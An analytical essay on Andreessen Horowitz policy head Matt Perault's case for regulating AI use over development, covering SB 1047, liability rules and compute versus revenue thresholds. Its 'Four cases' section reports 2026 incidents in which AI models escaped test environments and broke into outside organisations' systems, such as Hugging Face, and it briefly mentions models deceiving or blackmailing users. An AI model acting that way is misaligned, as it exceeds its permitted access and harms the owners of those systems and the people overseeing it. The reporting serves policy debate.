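# Matt Perault and Andreessen Horowitz on regulating AI use rather than AI development

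## Matt Perault, Andreessen Horowitz and the "Little Tech" agenda

Matt Perault is the head of artificial intelligence policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, usually called a16z, that invests in young companies. Perault argues that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave AI development largely free of special rules. His main reason is competition, because he says rules on building AI burden small companies more than large ones. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before any other outsider when they are considering a move on AI.

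Perault's background is in policy rather than engineering. According to his Andreessen Horowitz biography, he was head of global policy development at Facebook, then directed the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), and has also consulted on technology policy. The Information reported his appointment in mid-November 2024, according to ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault as head of AI policy* (2024). Pluribus News' *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation* described him as the "new" head of AI policy when it covered a speech he gave to state legislators in New Orleans that December.

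Perault held a version of his present view before a16z paid him to argue it. In *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, Perault and Brennen (2023), his colleague at UNC, addressed AI-generated political ads, for which legislators were then proposing watermarks, disclaimers and bans. They found little evidence that watermarks or disclaimers would help, and argued that it made little difference whether someone produced a deceptive ad with a generative model or with Photoshop. They wanted Congress and the states to outlaw voter suppression, whatever the technology used, and to fund the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to enforce existing laws. Perault makes much the same two recommendations for a16z. The 2023 paper also left room for a measure aimed at the technology itself, which was guidance from the Federal Election Commission on the bias that generative models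 can bring into ads.

### The agenda of July 2024

The firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), published *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024, a few months before Perault started his job. It gave the name "Little Tech" to technology startups, as opposed to the incumbents of Big Tech. The founders argue that America's strength rests on its technology, economy and military, and that startups lead the technology. Startups already have less money, fewer customers and weaker brands than the companies they challenge, and incumbents add to these disadvantages by lobbying for laws that newcomers cannot afford to obey. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant companies turn its regulation into protection for themselves. The founders blame it for monopoly and, in the end, for national stagnation, and they point to slower productivity growth since the 1970s. The link to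 stagnation is weak, because slow productivity growth has many possible causes and they give no evidence of how much of it capture explains.

The founders complained about investigations of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop disfavoured founders, defence procurement that favours incumbents, obstacles to large companies buying startups, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. They mentioned AI in only one line, as the next industry that regulators would treat the way they had treated blockchain. They also promised to support politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who oppose it, regardless of party or the politician's other beliefs.

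The agenda contains no account of how a government should regulate AI and does not distinguish between building a system and using one. Perault's job was to supply that account. He set out the argument in a January 2025 essay, and the firm worked it into a federal roadmap later that year. He also gave "Little Tech" a more concrete meaning. In Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), a February interview, he described portfolio companies that might consist of a founder and an engineer, with no general counsel or policy team. Facebook had hundreds of policy staff by the time he left. If both companies must carry out the same impact assessment, the startup has to divert a far larger share of the people who could be building or selling its product.

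Much of the work takes place in state legislatures. In New Orleans, Perault warned against copying Colorado's AI law, saying its risk assessments made it harder for startups to enter the market. That law also covers companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring, so his objections already went beyond rules on building models. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative planning a similar bill, was in the audience and was not persuaded. She told Pluribus News that industry always wants to see demonstrated harm first, and that legislators had already made the mistake of waiting for it with social media and data privacy.

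### Models, developers and deployers

In this debate, a model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using a huge body of examples until the outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Legislators now use figures like 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, for the largest models.

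A developer is the company that builds and trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. If a bank builds a loan-screening tool on another company's model, the bank is the deployer and the tool is an application. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Startups like open-weight models because they can build on them without paying for the training.

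The law can impose a duty at several points along this chain. A development rule binds whoever builds, trains or releases the model, however it is later used. A use-based rule would bind the bank because it uses AI to decide on loans. Under a conduct-based rule, such as the ban on discrimination in lending, the bank is liable for discriminating against applicants whether it used an AI system or a spreadsheet.

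California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the development rule that drew a16z into state politics. In its final form, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would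 check compliance every year, and the attorney general could sue.

Startup investors opposed the bill even though hardly any startup in 2024 spent $100 million on a single training run. They were partly concerned about open weights. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot stop others from removing the safeguards, and it may decide not to publish if it fears liability for what they do next. Small companies not mentioned in the bill would then lose the models they build on. Investors also hoped that some of their companies would one day train models of that size, and they objected in principle to holding developers responsible for what users do. Perault, who arrived after the fight over the bill, made the general complaint to the legislators in New Orleans that heavy burdens on developing models slow both innovation and competition.

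Pluribus News described a16z as a key opponent of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, criticising it for classifying models by size and cost without considering whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. His objection was close to the firm's argument, but he added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, which does not support leaving them unregulated.

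### The firm's interest

a16z makes money if AI companies do well, and it says so to the government in general terms. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a filing that Perault co-signed, the firm states that its funds hold investments in "numerous AI development firms" and calls itself a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. The filing gives neither names nor amounts. The firm as a whole is very large: Andreessen Horowitz's *The Power Brokers* announced $15 billion of new money and put its total regulatory assets at more than $90 billion, a figure that covers every industry it invests in.

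The firm's founders are also among the largest political donors in the field. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given the network $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*. Their $50 million is two-thirds of the $75.1 million raised by the network's lead super PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* classes the money as gifts from individuals because it did not come from the firm's own account. Latin Times, citing the New York Times, reports a broader total of more than $115 million in disclosed federal giving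 by the firm and its founders for the 2026 elections, which reflects their interest in cryptocurrency as well as AI.

The network has spent $37.6 million on races so far, by Citation Needed's count. The largest share, about $8.2 million, was spent opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, his state's law on the developers of the most capable models. Bores lost his congressional primary in June 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The network's biggest bet on a competitive seat in November was the South Carolina race, which it lost. After the elections, the network had just over $20 million left.

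Six days after the founders published their agenda, Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, called it a venture capitalist's wish list. His best evidence is that the agenda opposes a tax on unrealised gains, which would hit investors directly, and favours letting large companies buy small ones. A firm that wanted small companies to challenge large ones would at least have mixed feelings about such sales, but investors profit when a startup is sold to Google or Meta. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026, said the founders' claim to speak for Little Tech had never been convincing, because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta. The political money does not look much like Little Tech's either. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Leading the Future's backers as OpenAI's president and investors, and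 OpenAI is now worth close to $1 trillion.

Karpf goes too far when he says the agenda amounts to opposing a Federal Trade Commission that prevents fraud. Whatever the founders wanted in 2024, Perault has since argued that fraud and consumer protection laws apply to AI without exception, and that the agencies enforcing them need more staff, money and technical knowledge.

That position is awkward for the firm, as Johnston (2026) shows in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey of 18 of its investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million through an a16z programme and runs thousands of fake social media accounts on racks of real phones, so that AI-generated advertising will pass as the posts of ordinary people. Johnston picks the most notorious cases and does not claim that they represent the portfolio. But the problem with Doublespeed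 is how it uses AI. A government that took "regulate use" seriously would start with businesses like this one, and a16z would have a financial interest in the companies being regulated.

In ITIF's *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, a podcast recorded in June 2025, Perault himself raised the question of how a large firm can be a voice for small ones. He answered that few others do the job. Founders, he said, have no time to lobby in Washington, let alone in 50 state capitals, and only a handful of organisations, such as Engine and Y Combinator, speak for them. He also argued that the firm's interest is long-term. Its funds run for ten years, so a boom that ended in public fear and a crash would ruin its returns. On The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he cited the same long-term interest to deny that his goal was to have no AI policy.

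The first half of this answer is fair, because somebody has to represent startups in policy debates and investors can afford to. But it doesn't show that investors and startups want the same things. Perault acknowledged one gap: he had worked most with companies that had bigger teams, because the smallest often have nobody to take his call. The ten-year argument is less convincing, and a16z invested in Doublespeed despite having ten-year funds. The argument gives a16z a reason to care about harms that would turn the public against AI as a whole within the life of a fund. It gives much less reason to care about harms to outsiders that never affect the share price, or about damage to the industry's reputation that one portfolio company causes and all its competitors share.

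None of this makes Perault wrong. Whether an impact assessment costs a ten-person company proportionally more than it costs Microsoft is a question of fact, whoever raises it. The other side also has interests. Anthropic, a leading developer, is a major backer of Public First, the rival network that wants stronger safeguards, and on a16z's theory a company of Anthropic's size stands to gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot meet. Excluding every argument with money behind it would leave little to read on AI policy. Perault favoured rules on harms a year before he joined a16z, which suggests that he means what he says, though it may also be why the firm hired him.

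An interest is still a good reason to check the evidence, because advocates choose which facts to present. Perault's usual example of regulation that hurt startups is the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. In February 2025 he told the Technology Policy Institute that there had been relatively little research on its effects. By June, on the ITIF podcast, he was citing an unnamed competition scholar as saying that many studies had found less venture investment and fewer new companies, and that none had found the reverse. Both statements can be true, since a small number of studies can all reach the same conclusion. The second is more useful to a16z, and it is worth checking the studies before relying on it.

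## The argument for regulating use, premise by premise

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, set out his case in a short essay of 27 January 2025, as state legislatures were opening their new sessions. He does not number his premises, but there are five:

1. Governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how engineers make it.
2. Existing law already covers harm that people do with AI.
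3. Rules on development do not directly protect consumers.
4. The cost of complying with those rules falls hardest on startups.
5. New laws should respond to evidence of risk, and their benefits should exceed their costs, including the cost to competition.

### Use and conduct

"Use" in the essay's title can refer to the uses of AI or to the conduct of the people using it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, distinguished the two in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, which he wrote in May 2024, on the day OpenAI released that model. He separated both from the regulation of models, which corresponds roughly to regulating development. Ball prefers rules on conduct, and would have legislators amend the general law if AI makes possible a crime that existing law does not cover.

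Ball's example came from the launch, where an OpenAI researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess his mood. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same request might be illegal in a European classroom. Ball finds this absurd, because a person may lawfully read another person's face. The ban is less absurd when an employer's software scores every face in the office all day, which no manager could do. But the example shows how a rule on uses can prohibit harmless ones that its drafters never pictured.

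Perault mostly defends rules on conduct. His examples are murder, fraud, civil rights violations and sharing intimate images without consent, all of which the law can punish without mentioning AI. He proposes no list of regulated uses, and he opposes Colorado's law, which has one. The firm still conflates rules on conduct with rules on listed uses. In a January 2026 a16z podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, chief legal and policy officer Jai Ramaswamy told Perault that lawmakers should find the gaps in existing law and fill them with technology-neutral laws of general application, which he then called "use based".

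### Has the law left manufacture alone?

Perault points out that no single law governs the building of computers. The Scientific and Advanced Technology Act of 1992, which he credits with helping the internet boom, placed no duty on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data over a network. Legislators did not regulate the protocols behind websites and email either. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker rather than regulating how hammers are made. Ramaswamy adds that writing malware is not in itself a crime, since security testers use the same techniques to find weaknesses, but sending it to compromise someone else's computer is.

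Drugs, aircraft and cars have a different history. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the government has approved it, and aircraft designs need certification before airlines can fly them. Perault himself raised the examples of cars and airlines with Casado. Casado answered that a computer in an aeroplane does fall under aviation rules, so the rules depend on where the computer is used, and that decades of software policy already cover the rest. His answer describes how governments have treated software but gives no reason to count an AI model as the same kind of software.

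The buyer of a hammer can see what it will do, but a patient can't tell what a pill will do by looking at it, so somebody has to test the pill before sale. AI models are more like pills in this respect. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that users will generally be unable to detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. They compare AI developers to banks and would regulate the company rather than require drug-style approval, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it ships, whereas people keep finding new ways to attack a widely used AI system.

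The firm's own account of history also contains an exception. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, wrote that export restrictions on hardware such as computer chips had probably done the United States some good. Those restrictions limit what people can build before anyone has misused it. The historical record supports regulating conduct by default, with exceptions for technologies that are dangerous enough.

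### What existing law can reach

Perault relies on existing laws, including those on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and unfair or deceptive trade practices. These laws work only if agencies can enforce them. A16z's fuller, later statement, *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, concedes that liability rules otherwise become "paper tigers". Weak enforcement also makes development rules more tempting, because checking a company's paperwork is easier than prosecuting a fraud.

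Punishment after the event works badly for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has the same reason to avoid damage of ten times its value as damage of a hundred times its value. This problem is worst with small companies, which have the least to lose. And when people die, no payment can compensate them. Yet the guide suggests that legislators consider capping damages in AI cases and barring claims made more than a set period after a product's release. It also recommends that each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so if two of three responsible companies were bankrupt, the victim would bear their shares. The firm wants to keep insurance affordable for small developers, which is reasonable for ordinary claims. But for a disaster, these limits would weaken the deterrent that is supposed to make development rules unnecessary.

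The guide answers that American law mostly punishes harm after it happens, and that preventing it comes close to policing people before they commit a crime. That is true of most harms, but approval before sale is common where a single failure can kill many people, and the bills on frontier models were about failures of that size.

Liability also requires someone who can be held liable, and if a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, there may be no one with the intent that many offences require. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes treating whatever an AI model does as the act of the company that deployed it. Where an offence depends on intent, a court would consider whether the AI had that intent. The firm rejects no-fault liability because it would punish developers who had taken reasonable care. But the proposal leaves training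 and release unregulated, so it is closer to Perault's approach than a licensing scheme would be.

### Prevention at the source

The guide calls regulating development a "bank shot", meaning that it addresses harm indirectly, while regulating harm addresses it directly. A government that wants to reduce fraud can prosecute fraudsters, or it can require every company whose tool a fraudster might use to assess that risk in writing. Perault thinks the assessment burdens builders and does nothing to the criminal.

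The guide also presents the opposing case fairly. Law and economics scholars often want to place liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and users can't change a model's weights. One improvement by the developer reaches every product that other companies build on the model. The firm replies that a developer trying to bring the risk close to zero would refuse whole categories of requests and make its answers more generic, which would make the model less useful to everyone with a legitimate purpose. This is a good argument against demanding near-zero risk, but it doesn't show that the developer should have no duty to make cheap improvements. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that nobody can handle at the point of use, such as a system that deceives or blackmails its user.

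Rules that bind only downstream companies can even reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed this with a game-theory model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In its simplest version, a developer brings a technology to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². A downstream company then adapts it and raises the level to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Customers pay for safety, so the finished product earns rβ₁, which the two companies share. The regulator can require a minimum safety level from the downstream company, which must comply or abandon the product. If either company abandons it, both earn nothing.

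Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly. Without regulation, the developer raises the product's safety to 0.25 and the downstream company adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires only the downstream company to meet a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the downstream company still makes a small profit if it does all the safety work itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the downstream company's falls to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

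The loss in that example is tiny, but on the same assumptions any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and near the bottom of that range the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, and that the harmful range widens as the developer's share grows. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Requirements on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company can afford to invest because the other must invest too. Laufer and colleagues found the same two effects when they added performance as a second attribute and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer.

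This result is about incentives and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that customers pay for safety. Otherwise, the developer would invest nothing in it and would have no effort to withdraw. Laufer says in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes.

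A fixed minimum for downstream products is also a use-based rule, but Perault mainly wants general liability, which can apply to developers too. The study is relevant to his position to the extent that he would protect developers from that liability. The guide does propose presuming that the user is liable for what a model produces in response to a prompt, unless the developer is clearly at fault. A developer with that protection has a similar reason to leave safety to others.

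### Who pays for compliance

Perault expects development rules to leave consumers with fewer AI companies to choose from, because compliance takes up a larger share of a startup's staff than of a larger company's. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that rules on use can be heavier, because far more companies use AI than build it. They count only five to ten American companies building frontier systems. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to work, banking, insurance, healthcare and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm,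 because it determined who saw the advertisement. They see the EU AI Act as similarly burdensome.

The employer in their example is a small business, but by their own description HB 1709 exempted users that counted as small businesses. A larger employer would have been a better example. The mistake matters a little because Perault is concerned about the smallest companies, and the bill exempted them at least as users.

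Perault could accept most of this criticism. HB 1709 resembles the Colorado law he opposes, and a general ban on discrimination requires no plans or assessments. But if the objection is to paperwork for small companies, it does not apply to a development rule that covers only ten very large companies. Such a rule could still hurt startups indirectly by discouraging the release of open-weight models, and legislators would have to find a threshold that exempted small developers.

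General law can hurt startups too. Casado told Perault that a venture capitalist had just withdrawn an offer to a startup because of uncertainty about regulation, and that the startup would probably fail as a result. He also said that about 80 per cent of the startups he sees using open models use Chinese ones, and blamed regulation in part for the shortage of strong American alternatives. But the fear he described in most detail was of copyright lawsuits. Copyright is existing law that courts apply after the fact, which is the approach Perault recommends. The guide itself calls litigation a tax on startups' time and warns that pending cases could bring massive penalties for the makers of general-purpose tools. A clear statute might leave some startups with less legal risk than years of argument over what counts as negligence.

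### Waiting for evidence

Perault asks that new laws address "evidence-based risk". Casado's version of the test is marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, a chatbot that supplies them adds little risk. Casado counts only a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms did. He recalls that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models later ran for years with little effect on security. In the January 2026 discussion, he cited Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, for the view that AI's marginal risk is still an open research question.

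The question is still open, and the answer could be bad. Casado went well beyond Song's view when he wrote in 2024 that AI appeared to be "tremendously safe". Ramaswamy gave a better reason for waiting, which is that legislators cannot foresee what a technology will do. He said nobody could have written sensible rules for social media in 1998 because nobody knew what it would become.

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that the risks are uncertain, but they conclude that regulation should, for now, mainly produce evidence. They reason that the public depends on the large developers for most of what it knows about frontier models, and that dangerous properties may appear during training, when outsiders see least. If legislators can act only on evidence and developers decide how much of it to release, the industry in effect decides when legislators may act. The guide would partly remedy this by giving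 liability protection to developers that promptly report a model's failure to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The protection would help with companies that want to report, but it would do little to get reports from the others.

Casado also makes an argument that does not depend on evidence. He says a rule on development has to describe what it covers, but AI has no single definition. In his view, past definitions already look silly and companies will use the loopholes, so lawmakers can specify only uses. Ramaswamy expects a law about large language models to be irrelevant within about one model generation. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) gives this some support. Policymakers spent a decade designing rules around predictive AI, and many of the features they relied on matter less for systems that generate text and images. The paper recommends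 that regulation target use cases and impact.

But a rule on using AI to hire people needs a definition of AI, just as a rule on training AI does. HB 1709's definition covered everything from narrow scoring software to general-purpose models. Only conduct-based rules avoid the need for a definition, because they don't have to mention AI. Legislators also manage with imperfect definitions in other areas. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who think training compute is a poor trigger for regulation, say that using a proxy is not objectionable in itself.

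### Four cases

Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank. Perault's approach handles this well, because the swindler has criminal intent and his crime is the same as if he had written the messages himself. A special rule for AI-written fraud would add little, and an assessment by the chatbot's developer would not catch him. Police need the skills to find him. Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, recalls that investigators acquired such skills as cybercrime spread.

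A hiring tool that rejects qualified women more often than men is a harder case. Ramaswamy is right that using a model does not excuse an employer's discrimination. But a rejected applicant may not know that software screened her, and she cannot see how it treated everyone else. An employer that bought the tool from another company may not know how it treats applicants either. Somebody has to measure the results before anyone can enforce the law, and an impact assessment does that. HB 1709 would have required far too many assessments, but a narrow duty to test screening tools for bias would be a use-based rule that makes the general ban on discrimination easier to enforce.

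Suppose a chatbot designed to keep people talking draws a 13-year-old into a harmful dependence on it. The child is the user, so a presumption of user liability blames the victim. The guide's example of an exception is a developer who intentionally designs a product to do wrong, but this chatbot's makers intended no harm. Two of the guide's other principles fit better. One allows liability for defective design where a safer alternative existed whose benefits outweighed its costs, and the other is that children and mental health may need special liability regimes. Both are sensible, and both concern how a company built its product. The line between use and development is hard to draw when one company makes both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Perault asked Casado where the line would fall for such a company and got no clear answer.

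The fourth case is real. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run offline, but a configuration error had left an internet connection open. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm in these incidents came during the developers' own tests, before any customer was involved, whereas Guido Appenzeller told Perault in a conversation for a16z that regulation usually makes most sense once a product reaches the market. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect more such incidents, because developers will often be the first to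 use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

Perault could reply that a developer testing its model is using it, and that the law binds the developer like anyone else. But it is unclear whether the relevant law does. In January 2026 Ramaswamy had cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, as an example of punishing bad acts without regulating tools. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treat it as an open question whether a company is liable under that Act when its AI agent breaks into a computer system without direct human instruction. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act would probably forbid what OpenAI's models did if a person had done it. It also sees a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause such harm.

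Ordinary negligence law might cover some of this, and the no-fault proposal would treat OpenAI as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. Either would give developers a reason to isolate their tests properly, but only if someone finds out when they don't. Hugging Face detected its own breach. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. Arnold and Llerena conclude that state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report what happened. Those laws cover four kinds of incident. Three involve actual injury or very large losses, and the fourth requires both deception by the model and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

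Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for strengthening SB 53, the weaker law that California passed instead. A commentary in Lawfare warns against concluding simply that "we need regulation", and notes that the federal government had already used export controls to take models off the market. a16z has kept to its position. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, it published a conversation (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) in which the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argued that existing laws may already address many of AI's risks.

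Casado had allowed one exception in January, saying it might be time to discuss rules on development if someone built a system that its makers could not contain. He said nobody had shown such a system. The incidents do not quite meet that condition, since a simple error left Anthropic's tests open and both companies could still switch their models off, but they are the sort of evidence he was asking for. A duty to isolate dangerous tests and report failures would be a development rule, and in this case it would directly address the harm.

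## Compute thresholds, revenue thresholds and licensing

If legislators impose a duty on AI developers, they have to decide which developers it covers, usually by setting a threshold above which the law applies. Perault says legislators often assure him that a bill is not meant for small companies and ask how to exempt them. He took the question to Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, and they published their answer on 28 May 2025. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that thresholds based on training cost or training compute will catch startups, and that revenue works better.

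### What a model costs

Appenzeller and Perault divide training into three phases. In pre-training, a model learns general abilities from an enormous dataset, with little human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, curated dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a person or another model ranks them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. If one company did all of this, a regulator could estimate the cost by multiplying the number of operations by the price of running the chips.

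Several companies often share the work of developing a model. Suppose one developer spends $40 million on pre-training, and a second spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result. The second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the pre-training counts, so it is unclear whether a law with a $30 million threshold would cover it. The second developer may not be able to find out what the first one spent, because open-weight models are released without financial records.

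Appenzeller and Perault also estimate, without giving data, that up to 90 per cent of a model's cost comes before the final training run, from data preparation, software, experiments and failed attempts. Their best example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by distillation, training one model on the output of another. It collected about a million worked solutions from its own larger model and used them to fine-tune Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. The final run probably cost less than $1,000. The research behind the worked solutions very likely cost millions, and Meta and DeepSeek together spent something like $1 billion on the models involved.

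A statute can settle most disputes over a cost threshold by defining which costs count. California's vetoed SB 1047 counted only the cost of the computing used in training, at market prices, and the $100 million floor in the first version of New York's RAISE Act also applied to computing costs. Appenzeller and Perault warn that many models will pass $100 million once research costs are included, but neither bill included them. The DeepSeek example better supports the view that thresholds are too lenient. A developer spent less than $1,000 to transfer some of the abilities of a far more expensive model to another model, which a cost threshold that counted only the final training run would not cover.

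Perault also had a more specific complaint, telling The Cognitive Revolution that the RAISE Act's $100 million threshold appeared to be cumulative, with no time limit, so a startup that kept training $25 million models would eventually count as a large developer. The bill counted only spending on frontier models, so a startup training ordinary models would not have reached the threshold this way. But it treated some models distilled from frontier models as frontier models, so a startup that relied on distillation could have reached it. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York replaced both the cost floor and the language on distillation with California's wording in March 2026.

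### Why compute thresholds age

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". Appenzeller and Perault object that these thresholds go out of date as computers improve. They recall that in 2023 Pause AI, a campaign group, wanted government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later most commercial models were larger than that, and some open-weight ones had 670 billion parameters.

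In a follow-up conversation with Perault for a16z, apparently recorded in late 2025, Appenzeller called any number written into law "a time bomb". He said that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times as many as AI chips did ten years earlier. A single H100 would take nearly 800 years to perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold. A chip a thousand times faster would take less than ten months. If progress continued at that rate, hobbyists could cross the threshold at home within a couple of decades.

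Maldonado writes that no model had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed his order, and that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

As chips get faster and cheaper, a compute threshold becomes more burdensome and harder to enforce, but the models above it don't become safer. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so when anyone can afford to train one, and more people will have one by then.

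A fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models, but as algorithms improve it can also miss some that matter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match today's 10^26 model with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold.

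### Sparing startups or finding danger

Appenzeller and Perault judge a threshold by whether it spares startups. Most defenders of compute thresholds are instead trying to find the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone knows what those models can do.

The institute defends compute thresholds by first noting that models make fewer errors, fairly predictably, as training compute grows, while their practical abilities grow less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Since a developer cannot be sure what a larger model will be able to do, the institute would use a compute threshold as a first filter. Crossing it would lead to closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous abilities, but would not by itself prove that the model was dangerous.

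Legislators could skip the filter and regulate models that fail such tests. The institute objects that developers can run the tests only once they have a model, that no standard method exists, and that the tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and a regulator can later check the figure against a cloud provider's bills. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the threshold exempts most small companies even though it wasn't designed to.

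The institute does not claim the measure is precise. Another of its papers, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Small models trained on biological data may also be dangerous, and Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for those. The institute wants regulators to have the power to change the thresholds quickly, but Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator could keep up.

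Perault put the safety argument to Appenzeller in the a16z conversation. Appenzeller answered that nobody had given him a clear account of the threat, and that a small model trained for one task can be as capable at it as a large one. He is right about small models, and the institute concedes the point. But he also said that AI was "light years away" from doing anything by itself. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came less than a year later, so that judgement went out of date sooner than the 10^26 threshold did.

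Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute, because a company can earn billions from a harmless product and nothing from a dangerous model it has not released. Appenzeller and Perault say that a revenue threshold moves the law from regulating development to regulating use, because a company earns revenue only once customers are using its product. But the threshold determines which companies must obey a rule, not what the rule requires. A duty to test models before release regulates development whether it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or to companies with more than $500 million in sales.

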